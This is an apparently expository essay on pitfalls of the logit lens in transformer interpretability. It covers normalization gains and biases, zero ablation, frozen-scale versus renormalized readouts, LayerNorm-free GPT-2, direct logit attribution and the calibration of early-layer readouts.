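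The second part, W_U β, is the same list of numbers, one per token, for every input and every layer. How much it affects the ranking depends on how strongly the first part separates the tokens. Suppose W_U β is (0, 2, 1) for tokens A, B and C. If the first part is (6, 1, 0) for a final state, the total is (6, 3, 1), and A ranks first by a wide margin. If the first part is (1, 0.5, 0) for an early state, A still has the highest score before W_U β is added, but the total is (1, 2.5, 1), and B ranks first.

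In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found which tokens the bias β favours. They ran 5,000 sequences of web text through four sizes of GPT-2 and averaged the predicted distributions over all positions. They compared that average with each token's frequency in the training corpus, both with β in place and with β set to zero.

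| GPT-2 model | KL divergence from corpus frequencies, with β | Without β | Rank correlation of W_U β with frequency | Perplexity, with β | Without β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

In all four models, removing the bias lowered the probability of common tokens and raised that of rare ones. The effect was very large in GPT-2 small and slight in the two largest models. The two sizes of BERT behaved similarly, with the divergence rising from about 0.2 to 0.39. Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on machine-learning abstracts raised the correlation between its bias term and word frequency in those abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62.

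Another measurement suggests that the preference comes from the normalization, not the state. In the smaller BERT, vectors were nearly orthogonal to β just before it was added, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. An early readout that includes β therefore favours common words whether or not the early layers have computed anything about word frequency.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested only complete outputs, so their numbers don't measure how far the bias shifts an early readout. The small effect in GPT-2 XL doesn't rule out a larger one in early layers, because the model's bias term still orders tokens largely by frequency, and a final state may outweigh that bias even if an early state can't. In GPT-2 small the shift is large. Subtracting the bias from the readout at layer 0 drops the model's eventual top token from a median rank of 43 to 910. Much of that token's good early rank therefore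 came from a constant that favours common tokens, which are often the right answer.

The first GPT-2 plots apparently left out both the gain and the bias, so their early layers are not directly comparable with those of later studies. Llama models also lack the bias term, because they use RMSNorm, which has none. An RMSNorm model can still favour common words in its early readouts, since outlier dimensions can have an effect similar to that of the bias.

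### Deleting the later layers

The logit lens sets all later updates to zero, which researchers call zero ablation, so even a final normalization with no gain or bias would receive an unusual input. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is a fairly arbitrary value. If the later updates are far from zero on average, the model may depend on that average as a constant offset, which the lens removes along with the rest of the updates.

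Consider a model with two coordinates, in which the logits of tokens A and B are the first and second coordinates of the normalized state. Suppose the later layers add (0, −3) on average. With this average update, an early state of (2, 3) becomes (2, 0), and the model predicts A. The logit lens skips the later layers, normalizes (2, 3) directly, and predicts B. Skipping these layers changes the prediction even though their update was not specific to this input. Normalization scales the early state up to the standard length but does not add the missing offset.

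Belrose and colleagues measured how far early readouts favour some tokens overall. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged each layer's readouts over many tokens and compared the result with the average final distribution. The KL divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which were trained separately, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The final bias is present in both the early readouts and the final distribution, so it can't account for the whole gap, and the missing updates must also contribute.

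One remedy is to delete fewer layers. nostalgebraist tried keeping GPT-Neo's last layer, so that the final normalization received h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ), where F_L is that layer's update. This helped only partly, and GPT-Neo-2.7B's readouts still made little sense before layer 21.

Another remedy is to replace some of the later outputs with learned constants instead of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a lens that replaces the output of each later attention sublayer with a constant vector, trained to give the best predictions, and keeps the later feed-forward sublayers running. For GPT-2 XL, this takes at most about 77,000 learned parameters per readout, compared with about 2.6 million for the tuned lens, which passes each early state through a learned affine map before the final normalization. The new lens's prediction loss falls below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level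 the tuned lens doesn't reach even at the last layer.

By layer 35, the state at the position being read already contains nearly everything the model needs for its prediction, and the later attention sublayers could almost be replaced with constants. The state may not yet point toward the answer, however, because the remaining feed-forward sublayers still run in this lens and may convert the state into a form that the unembedding can use. The result is evidence about what information an early state contains, whereas the standard lens tests whether that information is already in the final format.

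### When the software has already normalized the state

Applying the final normalization to every returned hidden state can cause an error in the last row of a logit-lens plot, because the last state may already have been normalized. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states may not match the output labelled as the last hidden state, since some models normalize the last state, or process it in some other way, before returning it.

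Rescaling a vector a second time leaves it unchanged, but applying the gain a second time can change which token has the highest logit. In the three-coordinate example, the final state (12, 4, 2) gives logits of (0.81, 0.54, 0.27), so A is highest. A second pass rescales these to (1.39, 0.93, 0.46) and halves the first number again, giving (0.69, 0.93, 0.46). B is now highest, although the model's real output is A. In a LayerNorm model, the second pass also adds the bias again.

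The error would appear as a sudden change at the very end of the network, which is where studies of late alignment look for one. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the last returned state is already normalized, multiplying it by W_U alone reproduces the model's logits, which could suggest that the lens never needs normalization. Every earlier readout would then come from an unnormalized state. Written descriptions can leave this unclear. For example, the appendix of *The Latin Substrate* describes the lens as applying the unembedding and a softmax at each layer and doesn't mention normalization.

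Two checks catch both mistakes. The last-layer readout should match the model's own logits up to rounding error, and the code should apply exactly one final normalization to every state.

### Post-norm models

An early state in a post-norm model normally passes through many more normalizations before the output, so applying only the last one skips the rest. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens mainly for pre-norm models and say the logit lens was also designed mainly for such models.

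Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the lens to a post-norm model, the 15-layer network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They kept the idea of deleting later layers. For a readout after layer k, they set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but left the later normalizations in place, with their gains, and recomputed each mean and standard deviation for the truncated state. With F(h) equal to zero, each remaining sublayer reduces to

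h_new = Norm(α·h)

The factor α, about 2.34 in this network, is part of a scheme that stabilizes training. It has no effect here, because normalization cancels any positive multiplier.

Gains don't cancel in the same way. Each layer has two normalizations, so a state read after layer 5 passes through 20 more. A coordinate with a gain of 0.9 at all 20 shrinks to 12% of its size relative to a coordinate whose gain is always 1. The lens applies these multiplications without the updates that the complete network adds between them. Sandmann and colleagues keep the gains because every part of an early state passes through them on its way to the output.

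They dropped the biases of the later normalizations, which they regard as contributions from the deleted layers. Keeping the biases made little difference. The share of chess puzzles that a layer's readout solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points.

They also preferred deletion to a trained lens, for a reason that applies to language models too. Training a tuned lens rewards agreement with the final output, which makes it harder to find cases where an early layer is right and the final output is wrong. Leela's middle-layer readouts often contain the winning move in puzzles that the full network gets wrong.

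The adapted lens gives sensible early readouts. In a tournament between the layers, the readout of the raw input had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 351. The sixth layer reached 993, the twelfth 1,117 and the full network 2,268. But each layer's ranking of the possible moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, where the correlation rose sharply. Entropy stayed roughly constant throughout, so the layers were changing the ranking of moves and not just increasing confidence.

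Late alignment appears here even though every sublayer ends by rescaling the residual stream, which prevents its norm from building up over many layers. Norm growth is therefore not necessary for late alignment, at least in a chess network. The compounded gains may still account for some of the early disagreement, since they distort the earliest states most.

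## Raw, renormalized and frozen-scale readouts compared

The standard logit lens divides each residual-stream state by its own scale, so norm growth does not affect the readout. Some curves described as logit-lens results use a different divisor, and norm growth alone can make those curves rise in later layers.

### Three choices of divisor

Let μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ be the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of h_ℓ, for one input and one token position. (In an RMSNorm model, σ_ℓ is the root mean square, and there is no mean to subtract.) Three readouts are then possible:

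raw: W_U · h_ℓ

renormalized: W_U · (γ ⊙ (h_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ) + W_U · β

frozen-scale: W_U · (γ ⊙ (h_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_L)

The raw readout is the dot product of the state with each token's row of the unembedding. The model never computes this product, which differs from the model's logits even at the last layer. In GPT-2 small, where σ_L is nearly 16, a true logit difference of 3.5 would appear as about 56 in the raw readout, even with the gain included.

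The renormalized readout is the standard logit lens. It gives the output the model would produce if it stopped after layer ℓ.

The frozen-scale readout measures how much h_ℓ contributes to the model's actual logits through the running sum alone. It excludes what later layers compute from h_ℓ, as well as the bias, which does not come from any state.

Every frozen-scale readout on a given input has the same divisor, so the readouts of the embedding and all the updates sum to the final logits, apart from the bias. This decomposition is called direct logit attribution. In *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the logits of RMSNorm models as such a sum and treat each term as one layer's prediction, applying a softmax to each term in their experiments. But a term's size depends on the size of the layer's output, so a layer that writes a short vector appears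 to make a nearly flat prediction whatever the vector's direction.

Renormalized readouts are not additive across layers because the divisor changes from one layer to the next. The difference between two neighbouring renormalized readouts therefore reflects both what the layer added to the residual stream and the change in scale.

### How the readouts are related

Take two tokens, a and b, and let w be the difference between their rows of W_U, multiplied coordinate by coordinate by the gain. Without the bias, the logit difference between the tokens is

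D_renorm(ℓ) = w · (h_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ

D_frozen(ℓ) = w · (h_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_L

Only the divisors differ, so

D_frozen(ℓ) = D_renorm(ℓ) · σ_ℓ/σ_L

The ratio σ_ℓ/σ_L is always positive, so the two readouts rank the tokens identically and only the margins differ. Readers therefore can't tell from top-1 agreement or rank which readout a study used.

When the gain is included and the mean is close to zero, a raw logit difference is σ_L times the frozen-scale one, so the two curves have the same shape on a single input. Averages over many inputs can differ in shape because σ_L varies between inputs, and the raw average gives more weight to inputs with large final states.

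Adding the bias back can make the renormalized and frozen-scale readouts rank tokens differently. Suppose an early state favours A over B by 4 after renormalization, and the bias favours B by 1. The renormalized readout then puts A ahead by 3. If the early state's scale is a fifth of the final one, the frozen-scale margin before the bias is 0.8, and adding the full bias puts B ahead by 0.2. A frozen-scale readout that includes the bias therefore favours common words in early layers even more than the standard lens does.

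### A rise that comes entirely from scale

GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Suppose the state's direction stayed the same over this range and its renormalized logit difference for some pair of tokens was always 4. The table compares the renormalized readout with one whose scale is frozen at layer 41.

| Layer | Scale relative to layer 41 | Renormalized difference | Frozen-scale difference |
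| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 4 | 1.22 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 4 | 1.81 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |

The whole rise in the frozen-scale curve comes from scale, because the model would have given the same output if it had stopped at any of these layers. The curve looks like a prediction that forms late because it gains 0.4 over the first nine layers and 1.3 over the last nine. The odds it implies between the two tokens rise from about 2 to 1 at layer 5 to 55 to 1 at layer 41. Freezing the scale at the true last layer instead would multiply all five values by the same number and leave the shape unchanged.

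The curve still correctly shows where the final logits come from, because the later layers write longer vectors. It misleads readers who take it to show where the model reaches its answer.

Computing both the renormalized and frozen-scale readouts separates the effect of scale from the effect of direction. As long as the logit difference stays positive, its growth in the frozen-scale readout equals its growth in the renormalized readout multiplied by the growth in scale. For example, if a frozen-scale difference rose tenfold between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, scale would account for a factor of 4.9 and a change of direction for the remaining factor of about 2.

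### When renormalizing exaggerates an early state

Renormalizing can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose again that the state at layer 5 favours A over B by 4 after renormalization, but the later layers change its direction and the model ends up favouring B by 1 at layer 41, treated here as the last layer for simplicity.

In the frozen-scale readout, the early state contributes only 0.8 to the final margin and the later layers contribute −1.8, so a fairly modest later contribution was enough to outweigh the early one. The renormalized curve falls from 4 to −1, which looks like the reversal of a nearly settled prediction of A. The renormalized readout shows the early state as strongly as a finished prediction because it discards the state's length, which determines how much the state counts in the final sum.

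An early state can matter even if its direct contribution is small. The next layer normalizes its own input, so it receives the early direction at full strength and may use it to compute further output. The frozen-scale readout attributes that output to the later layer.

### The same function with two meanings

The TransformerLens library has used both conventions under the same function name. Its accumulated-residual function, which the documentation recommends for logit-lens analysis, returns the states of successive layers and can optionally apply the final normalization. In an earlier version of the code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, that option passed the states to a helper function. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, the helper divided them by "cached scale factors" from the model's own run. For states read at the output,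 the cached factor is σ_L, so the result was a frozen-scale readout.

The June 2026 code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) recomputes the mean and scale for each state when the user requests all layers through to the output, so the same call now gives a renormalized readout. The functions for direct logit attribution still use the stored scale by default, because the contributions would not add up otherwise. When the normalization option is off, which is the default, multiplying the returned states by W_U gives a raw readout.

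The two versions can therefore produce different curves from the same model and prompt. If a paper names only the function, readers cannot tell which readout it used.

Both versions of the documentation include the same example, which follows the rank of " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a very small model. The rank improves from 4,442 at the embedding to 78 before the seventh layer, worsens to 387 before the eighth and reaches 6 at the output. The ranks are identical in both versions, as the formulas predict.

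### A frozen-scale curve from GPT-2 small

The "Logit Lens" section of TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* plots a frozen-scale curve. On eight prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small favours the right name (here "Mary") by an average of 3.55 logits. The notebook describes the curve as a simulation of deleting all later layers, but its code divides every state by the final scale. Deleting those layers would also change the divisor, so the description fits only the renormalized readout.

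The bias has no effect on this average. It favours "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit, but each pair of names appears twice, the second time with the roles swapped, so the two effects cancel.

According to the notebook, the model can't do the task at all until layer 7. Almost all of its performance comes from the attention sublayer of layer 9, and performance then declines. Scale growth can't explain most of this pattern. The scale of GPT-2 small rises from about 2 to nearly 16 over eleven layers, about 21% per layer on average. If the direction stayed fixed, a 21% rise in scale would raise the frozen-scale difference by the same percentage, far less than the jump at layer 9.

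If the scale keeps growing after layer 9, the decline there also reflects a real change in the residual stream's direction. Growth alone would push the frozen-scale curve up, so the renormalized difference must be falling even faster than the frozen-scale one.

Activation patching in the same notebook separately indicates that the information needed to choose the name moves to the last token position at around layers 7 and 8. Before then, the state at that position contained little information about the answer, whatever the divisor. The flat early part of the curve is weaker evidence on its own, because freezing the scale shrinks any preference after the first layer to about an eighth of its renormalized size.

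### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The notebook defends the fixed scale as an acceptable approximation. The scale depends on everything in the stream, it argues, while usually only a few directions matter to any one component. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made it possible to check this by producing versions of GPT-2 in which the scale really is fixed. They replaced each LayerNorm with

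FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Here σ̄ is a constant, set to the average standard deviation at that point in the network. It is the same for every input and token position, whereas a frozen-scale readout uses a separate σ_L for each position. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so with σ̄ fixed the output is a linear map of x plus a constant offset.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time while continuing to train the models on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. They first replaced the normalizations before the feed-forward sublayers, then those in the attention sublayers, and then the final normalization. In attention, they treated the input that determines which positions a head attends to separately from the input that determines what it copies, because this made training more stable. They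 recomputed the average scale during training and froze it when they made each replacement.

They also added a penalty on differences in scale between token positions, measured at the final normalization. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for larger models.

The table gives the average prediction loss on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The control models received the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

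| GPT-2 model | Extra training steps | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the original models. Some of that increase came from the extra training, and the increase over the controls was only 0.01 to 0.06. On OpenWebText itself, all four models without LayerNorm did slightly better than the originals because they had trained on that text. They did slightly worse than the controls, and longer training did not close the gap.

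The fixed scale failed badly on a few texts. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to extreme overconfidence on a small number of sequences. This probably happens because a constant divisor doesn't adjust for the size of the state, so an unusually large state produces unusually large logits.

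The models also adapted to the constant. In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the norm at the first token position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, even in experiments without the penalty. The model without LayerNorm also makes more confident predictions, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, partly because some neurons in the original regulate confidence through the final normalization.

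Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". A later workshop abstract, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara et al., 2025), claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the original weights depend on LayerNorm and the models needed retraining to work without it.

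### How accurate is direct logit attribution?

To find the true direct effect of a component, one can subtract its output c from the final state r, apply the final normalization again and see how much the logits change:

DE(c) = W_U · Norm_final(r) − W_U · Norm_final(r − c)

Direct logit attribution instead divides c by the scale of r. Subtracting c would also change the scale, and attribution ignores that change.

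Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute error of the attribution by the average size of the true effect. The result was 49% for the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% for the control. Without LayerNorm it was exactly zero, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. The 49% error in the original model shows that the approximation can be poor for individual heads.

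A short derivation suggests why. Let σ_rest be the scale of r − c, and let z_rest be the token's logit, without the bias, after the removal and renormalization. Then

DE(c) − DLA(c) = z_rest · (σ_rest/σ_L − 1)

where DLA(c) is the contribution that direct logit attribution assigns to the component. The error is thus proportional to the logit from everything else in the stream, which is usually much larger than the contribution of one head. In one of the notebook's prompts, "Mary" has a logit of about 18. Suppose that a head contributes 0.5 to it according to direct logit attribution, and that removing the head lowers the scale by 1%. The error is then about −0.18, and the true direct effect is only 0.32.

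Logit differences should be affected much less, because a change of scale affects both tokens. In the same prompt, the logit for "Mary" is 2.7 higher than the logit for "John", so a 1% change in scale produces an error of about 0.03. The 49% figure therefore does not apply directly to the name-task curve.

Fixing the scale also leaves the model's other nonlinearities in place. Baroni and colleagues used 480 name-task prompts to test attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching with less compute. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error, but the estimates were no more accurate in GPT-2 small without LayerNorm than with it.

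The head measurements do not show how well the frozen-scale readout works for a whole early state. An early state can make up much more of the final state than one head does, so removing it can change the scale far more. In the example with a fixed direction, subtracting the layer-5 state from the layer-41 state leaves a shorter vector in the same direction. Normalization restores its length, so the true direct effect on the logit difference is zero, while the frozen-scale readout gives 0.8.

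In a model without LayerNorm, the divisor stays the same if the model stops early, so apart from the bias, the frozen-scale readout is exactly the output the model would give if it stopped after that layer. Growth in the stream would make that output more decisive with depth, even if the state's direction stayed the same. A late rise caused by scale would then be part of the model's real behaviour, whereas in the original GPT-2 the final normalization removes it. Early readouts from the modified models therefore cannot show how much of the late alignment in the originals comes from scale.

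## Why the confidence of an early readout is hard to interpret

The standard logit lens divides out the norm of every state, so norm growth alone can't make one readout more confident than another. The readouts still differ in confidence, and part of that difference may be unrelated to which tokens a state favours.

### Effective temperature

Dividing every logit by the same positive number T keeps the tokens in order but changes their probabilities:

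p_v = exp(z_v/T) / Σ_u exp(z_u/T)

The temperature T is the number that divides the logits before the softmax. At T = 0.5, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. A readout's effective temperature is how flat its probabilities are for a given pattern of logits, and it is useful only for comparisons. If every logit at layer 20 is half the matching logit at layer 30, the two readouts differ only in that layer 20 has twice the effective temperature.

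Entropy is very sensitive to temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write β for 1/T and show that

dH/dβ = −β · Var(z)

where H is the entropy and the variance is taken over tokens drawn from the tempered distribution. Suppose the logits of a vocabulary of V tokens follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(βz) shifts its mean but leaves its variance at s². At β = 0 every token is equally likely and the entropy is ln V, so integrating from there to β = 1 gives

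H ≈ ln V − s²/2

For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, ln V is 10.82. With s = 1, the entropy is about 10.3 nats, the same as for a uniform choice among about 30,000 tokens. With s = 3, it is about 6.3 nats, the same as for a uniform choice among about 560. Tripling the logits can therefore lower the entropy by four nats without changing the ranking of the tokens. The approximation holds only while s is small. At s = 4.65 it gives an entropy of zero, though the true entropy is still positive.

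| Measure | Effect of multiplying all logits by one positive number |
| --- | --- |
| Top-1 agreement, accuracy | None |
| Rank of the final answer | None |
| Correlation between the logits of two readouts | None |
| Difference between two tokens' logits | Sign stays, size changes |
| Probability of the final answer | Changes |
| Entropy | Changes |
| KL divergence from the final output | Changes |
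| Which of two inputs has the more confident readout | Can reverse |

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out that two inputs with equal confidence can have different confidence after a change of temperature, because the new confidence depends on the whole distribution. A temperature change can even reverse the order of two readouts. For example, (0.52, 0.48, 0) is slightly more confident than (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), but at T = 0.5 their top probabilities become 0.54 and 0.67.

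Mattei and Loureiro note that raising the temperature flattens each individual distribution but need not flatten their average over inputs. The 4-to-5-bit bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo compares averaged distributions, so it also depends on temperature, in a direction that is hard to predict. Belrose and colleagues also used Aitchison similarity, which avoids this problem because the overall size of the logits cancels. It is a cosine between two sets of centred log-probabilities, weighted so that rare tokens count for less. They applied it to changes in readouts, but it would work equally well for comparing an early readout with the final one.

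All of this assumes that the whole logit vector is rescaled. In a LayerNorm model, rescaling only the state's part leaves the bias term W_U β unchanged, which can change the ranking. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that the only linear adjustments of logits that always preserve the top choice are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant shared by all tokens. Because W_U β differs from token to token, a change of temperature is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the bias is rescaled too, or is absent.

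### Sharpness depends on what the unembedding ignores

After rescaling, every state has norm √d. The size of its logits then depends on how much of that length lies in directions that W_U reads. Take a state made of a part a, which W_U turns into logits, and an orthogonal part b, which W_U ignores. (For simplicity, treat the gain as part of W_U.) Normalization divides both parts by the same scale, so the logits are proportional to

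‖a‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

If ‖a‖ = 3 and the ignored part b is zero, this factor is 1. If ‖b‖ = 4 instead, the factor is 0.6. A logit difference of 5 between two tokens would then shrink to 3, and the odds between them would fall from 148:1 to 20:1, although a is the same in both cases.

An early readout can be flat because most of the state holds information for later layers, even if the readable part already clearly favours one token. It can also be sharp because the state holds little besides the readable part. In either case, the sharpness does not measure how strongly the evidence so far supports the top token.

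Training does not correct this by adjusting the norm of the last state. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, derive the reason in one line. Scaling the final state h leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so it leaves the loss ℓ unchanged, and the gradient has no component along h:

∇_h ℓ · h = 0

(The result is exact when the small constant in the divisor is zero.) Without the final normalization, the situation is different. If the correct token has probability p and leads every other token by a margin of at least m > 0, then

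∇_h ℓ · h ≤ −(1 − p) · m

The right-hand side is negative, so a training step lengthens h. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first token is correct, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Kanavalau and colleagues call this tendency logit chasing. They observed it in small models trained on the TinyStories dataset, after gradually replacing every normalization layer with a fixed scaling. The logits grew rapidly, and a penalty that held the final state near a target scale largely stopped the growth.

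With final normalization, increasing the final state's norm does not lower the loss. The norm can still grow as a by-product of other changes, as it does in most pre-norm models, but only a change in the state's direction can change the model's confidence.

### Neurons that turn confidence down

Some neurons in the last layer appear to do this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the fact that these weights stayed large suggested that the neurons were useful in some other way.

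GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix, W_U, maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits. Its singular values, which measure how strongly each of 768 orthogonal directions affects the logits, drop close to zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to the last dozen or so directions, which have little direct effect on the logits. Their output still increases the norm of the residual state, which enlarges the divisor in the final normalization and shrinks the logits that come from the rest of the state.

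To shrink the logits by 10% through the final normalization, a write orthogonal to the state needs a norm 48% as large as the state's, since √(1 + 0.48²) is about 1.11. A smaller write is enough if the state already has a component in the same direction.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of them only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen. A readout that freezes the divisor would therefore miss most of what these neurons do. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

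When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 small becomes much more confident the second time. Holding one entropy neuron at its average level from the first pass reduced the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

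Baroni and colleagues repeated the test in their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 medium, they identified the same three leading entropy neurons before and after removing LayerNorm. Fixing each neuron at its average raised the loss in the original model, raised it less in the control with extra training, and did not raise it in the model without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because with a constant divisor, a write that W_U maps to zero can't affect the output. Calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034 in the model without LayerNorm and apparently 0.019 in the original. (The paper prints 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the neurons' effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

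A logit-lens readout taken before the last layer lacks these writes, so it can be sharper than the model's output while ranking the same token first. KL divergence would count the difference in sharpness as disagreement. The size of this difference on typical text is unknown because both studies measured complete outputs.

Late layers also adjust confidence in ways that a temperature can't reproduce. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. This moves the output toward or away from the tokens' overall frequency distribution, and it can change how the tokens rank.

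### Calibration measured layer by layer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

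Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to compute calibration error at every layer. They gave Phi-2 four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% up to about layer 22 and levelled off at around layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, a stage that Joshi and colleagues call the confidence correction phase. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models behaved similarly.

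A change in effective temperature would produce this pattern of stable accuracy and changing calibration error. A system that stopped Phi-2 at layer 28 would indeed give overconfident answers. But the curve doesn't show that the last layers contain a dedicated mechanism for correcting confidence, because anything they add to the residual stream in directions to which W_U is mostly insensitive would also lower confidence.

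Joshi and colleagues looked for a contribution from entropy neurons by deleting the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of W_U's singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and expected calibration error fluctuated only slightly. This test can't detect the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues describe, because the model computes the final layer normalization's divisor from the whole state before applying W_U, so removing directions from W_U doesn't change the divisor.

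They also added the average direction of the last three layers' updates to the residual stream, which improved Phi-2's calibration without reducing accuracy. This vector was not confined to the directions that W_U maps to near zero, but it could still work partly by enlarging the final normalization's divisor. Adding a random vector of the same length would help test this. The direction found in Phi-2 did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2.

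Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, applied the same method to fake-news detection. They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether articles from three collections were real or fake, with the answers labelled A and B in random order. They then asked again after another model had rewritten the articles in a different style. Some rewrites put fake stories in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones in the style of a tabloid.

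Several of the findings do not depend on the temperature of early readouts. Temperature does not affect accuracy, which the rewrites cut to between 56% and 69% of its original level. The most damaging set of rewrites pushed it below 50% in all nine combinations of model and collection. Calibration error at the last layer rose by 0.23 to 0.35, and this increase also reflects the models' own behavior, because the last readout is their actual output.

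The account of what happens between layers is less secure. On the original articles, confidence rose above accuracy in the upper layers and then fell, as in Phi-2. Singh and colleagues' figures for Llama-3-8B on one collection, LUN, cast doubt on their conclusion that rewriting breaks this self-correction and leaves the models just as confident. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error. On the original articles, accuracy was 0.869 and the error 0.016, so average confidence was at least 0.85. On the rewritten ones, accuracy averaged about 0.49 and the error about 0.34, so average confidence was at most 0.82. The paper reports confidence near 0.95 in the upper layers on rewritten articles, so the last layers must have lowered it there too, but rewriting had lowered accuracy much further.

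The study also compares two definitions of confidence, one using the top token in the whole vocabulary and one using only A and B. They agree closely at the last layer, but this doesn't test the temperature, because rescaling the logits changes both.

### A test with one number per layer

A simple test could separate temperature from the rest. For each layer ℓ, take the renormalized logits z_ℓ and find the single temperature T_ℓ that minimizes the average KL divergence from the final output p:

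T_ℓ = argmin_T average of KL(p ‖ softmax(z_ℓ/T))

The drop in divergence after fitting the temperature T is the part due to temperature, and removing the rest would require changing the pattern of logits. The fit is easy because the divergence is convex in 1/T, so it has no misleading local minima.

Consider again a final output of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and three possible early readouts.

| Early readout | KL divergence at T = 1 | Best T | KL divergence at best T | Share removed |
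| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.59, 0.26, 0.15) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |
| (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 52% |
| (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) | 0.54 | Infinite | 0.49 | 10% |

In the top readout, the logit differences have the right pattern but are half as large as they should be. The middle readout gives the right token the highest logit but swaps the order of the other two. The bottom readout gives the wrong token the highest logit, and adjusting the temperature can at best make its distribution uniform.

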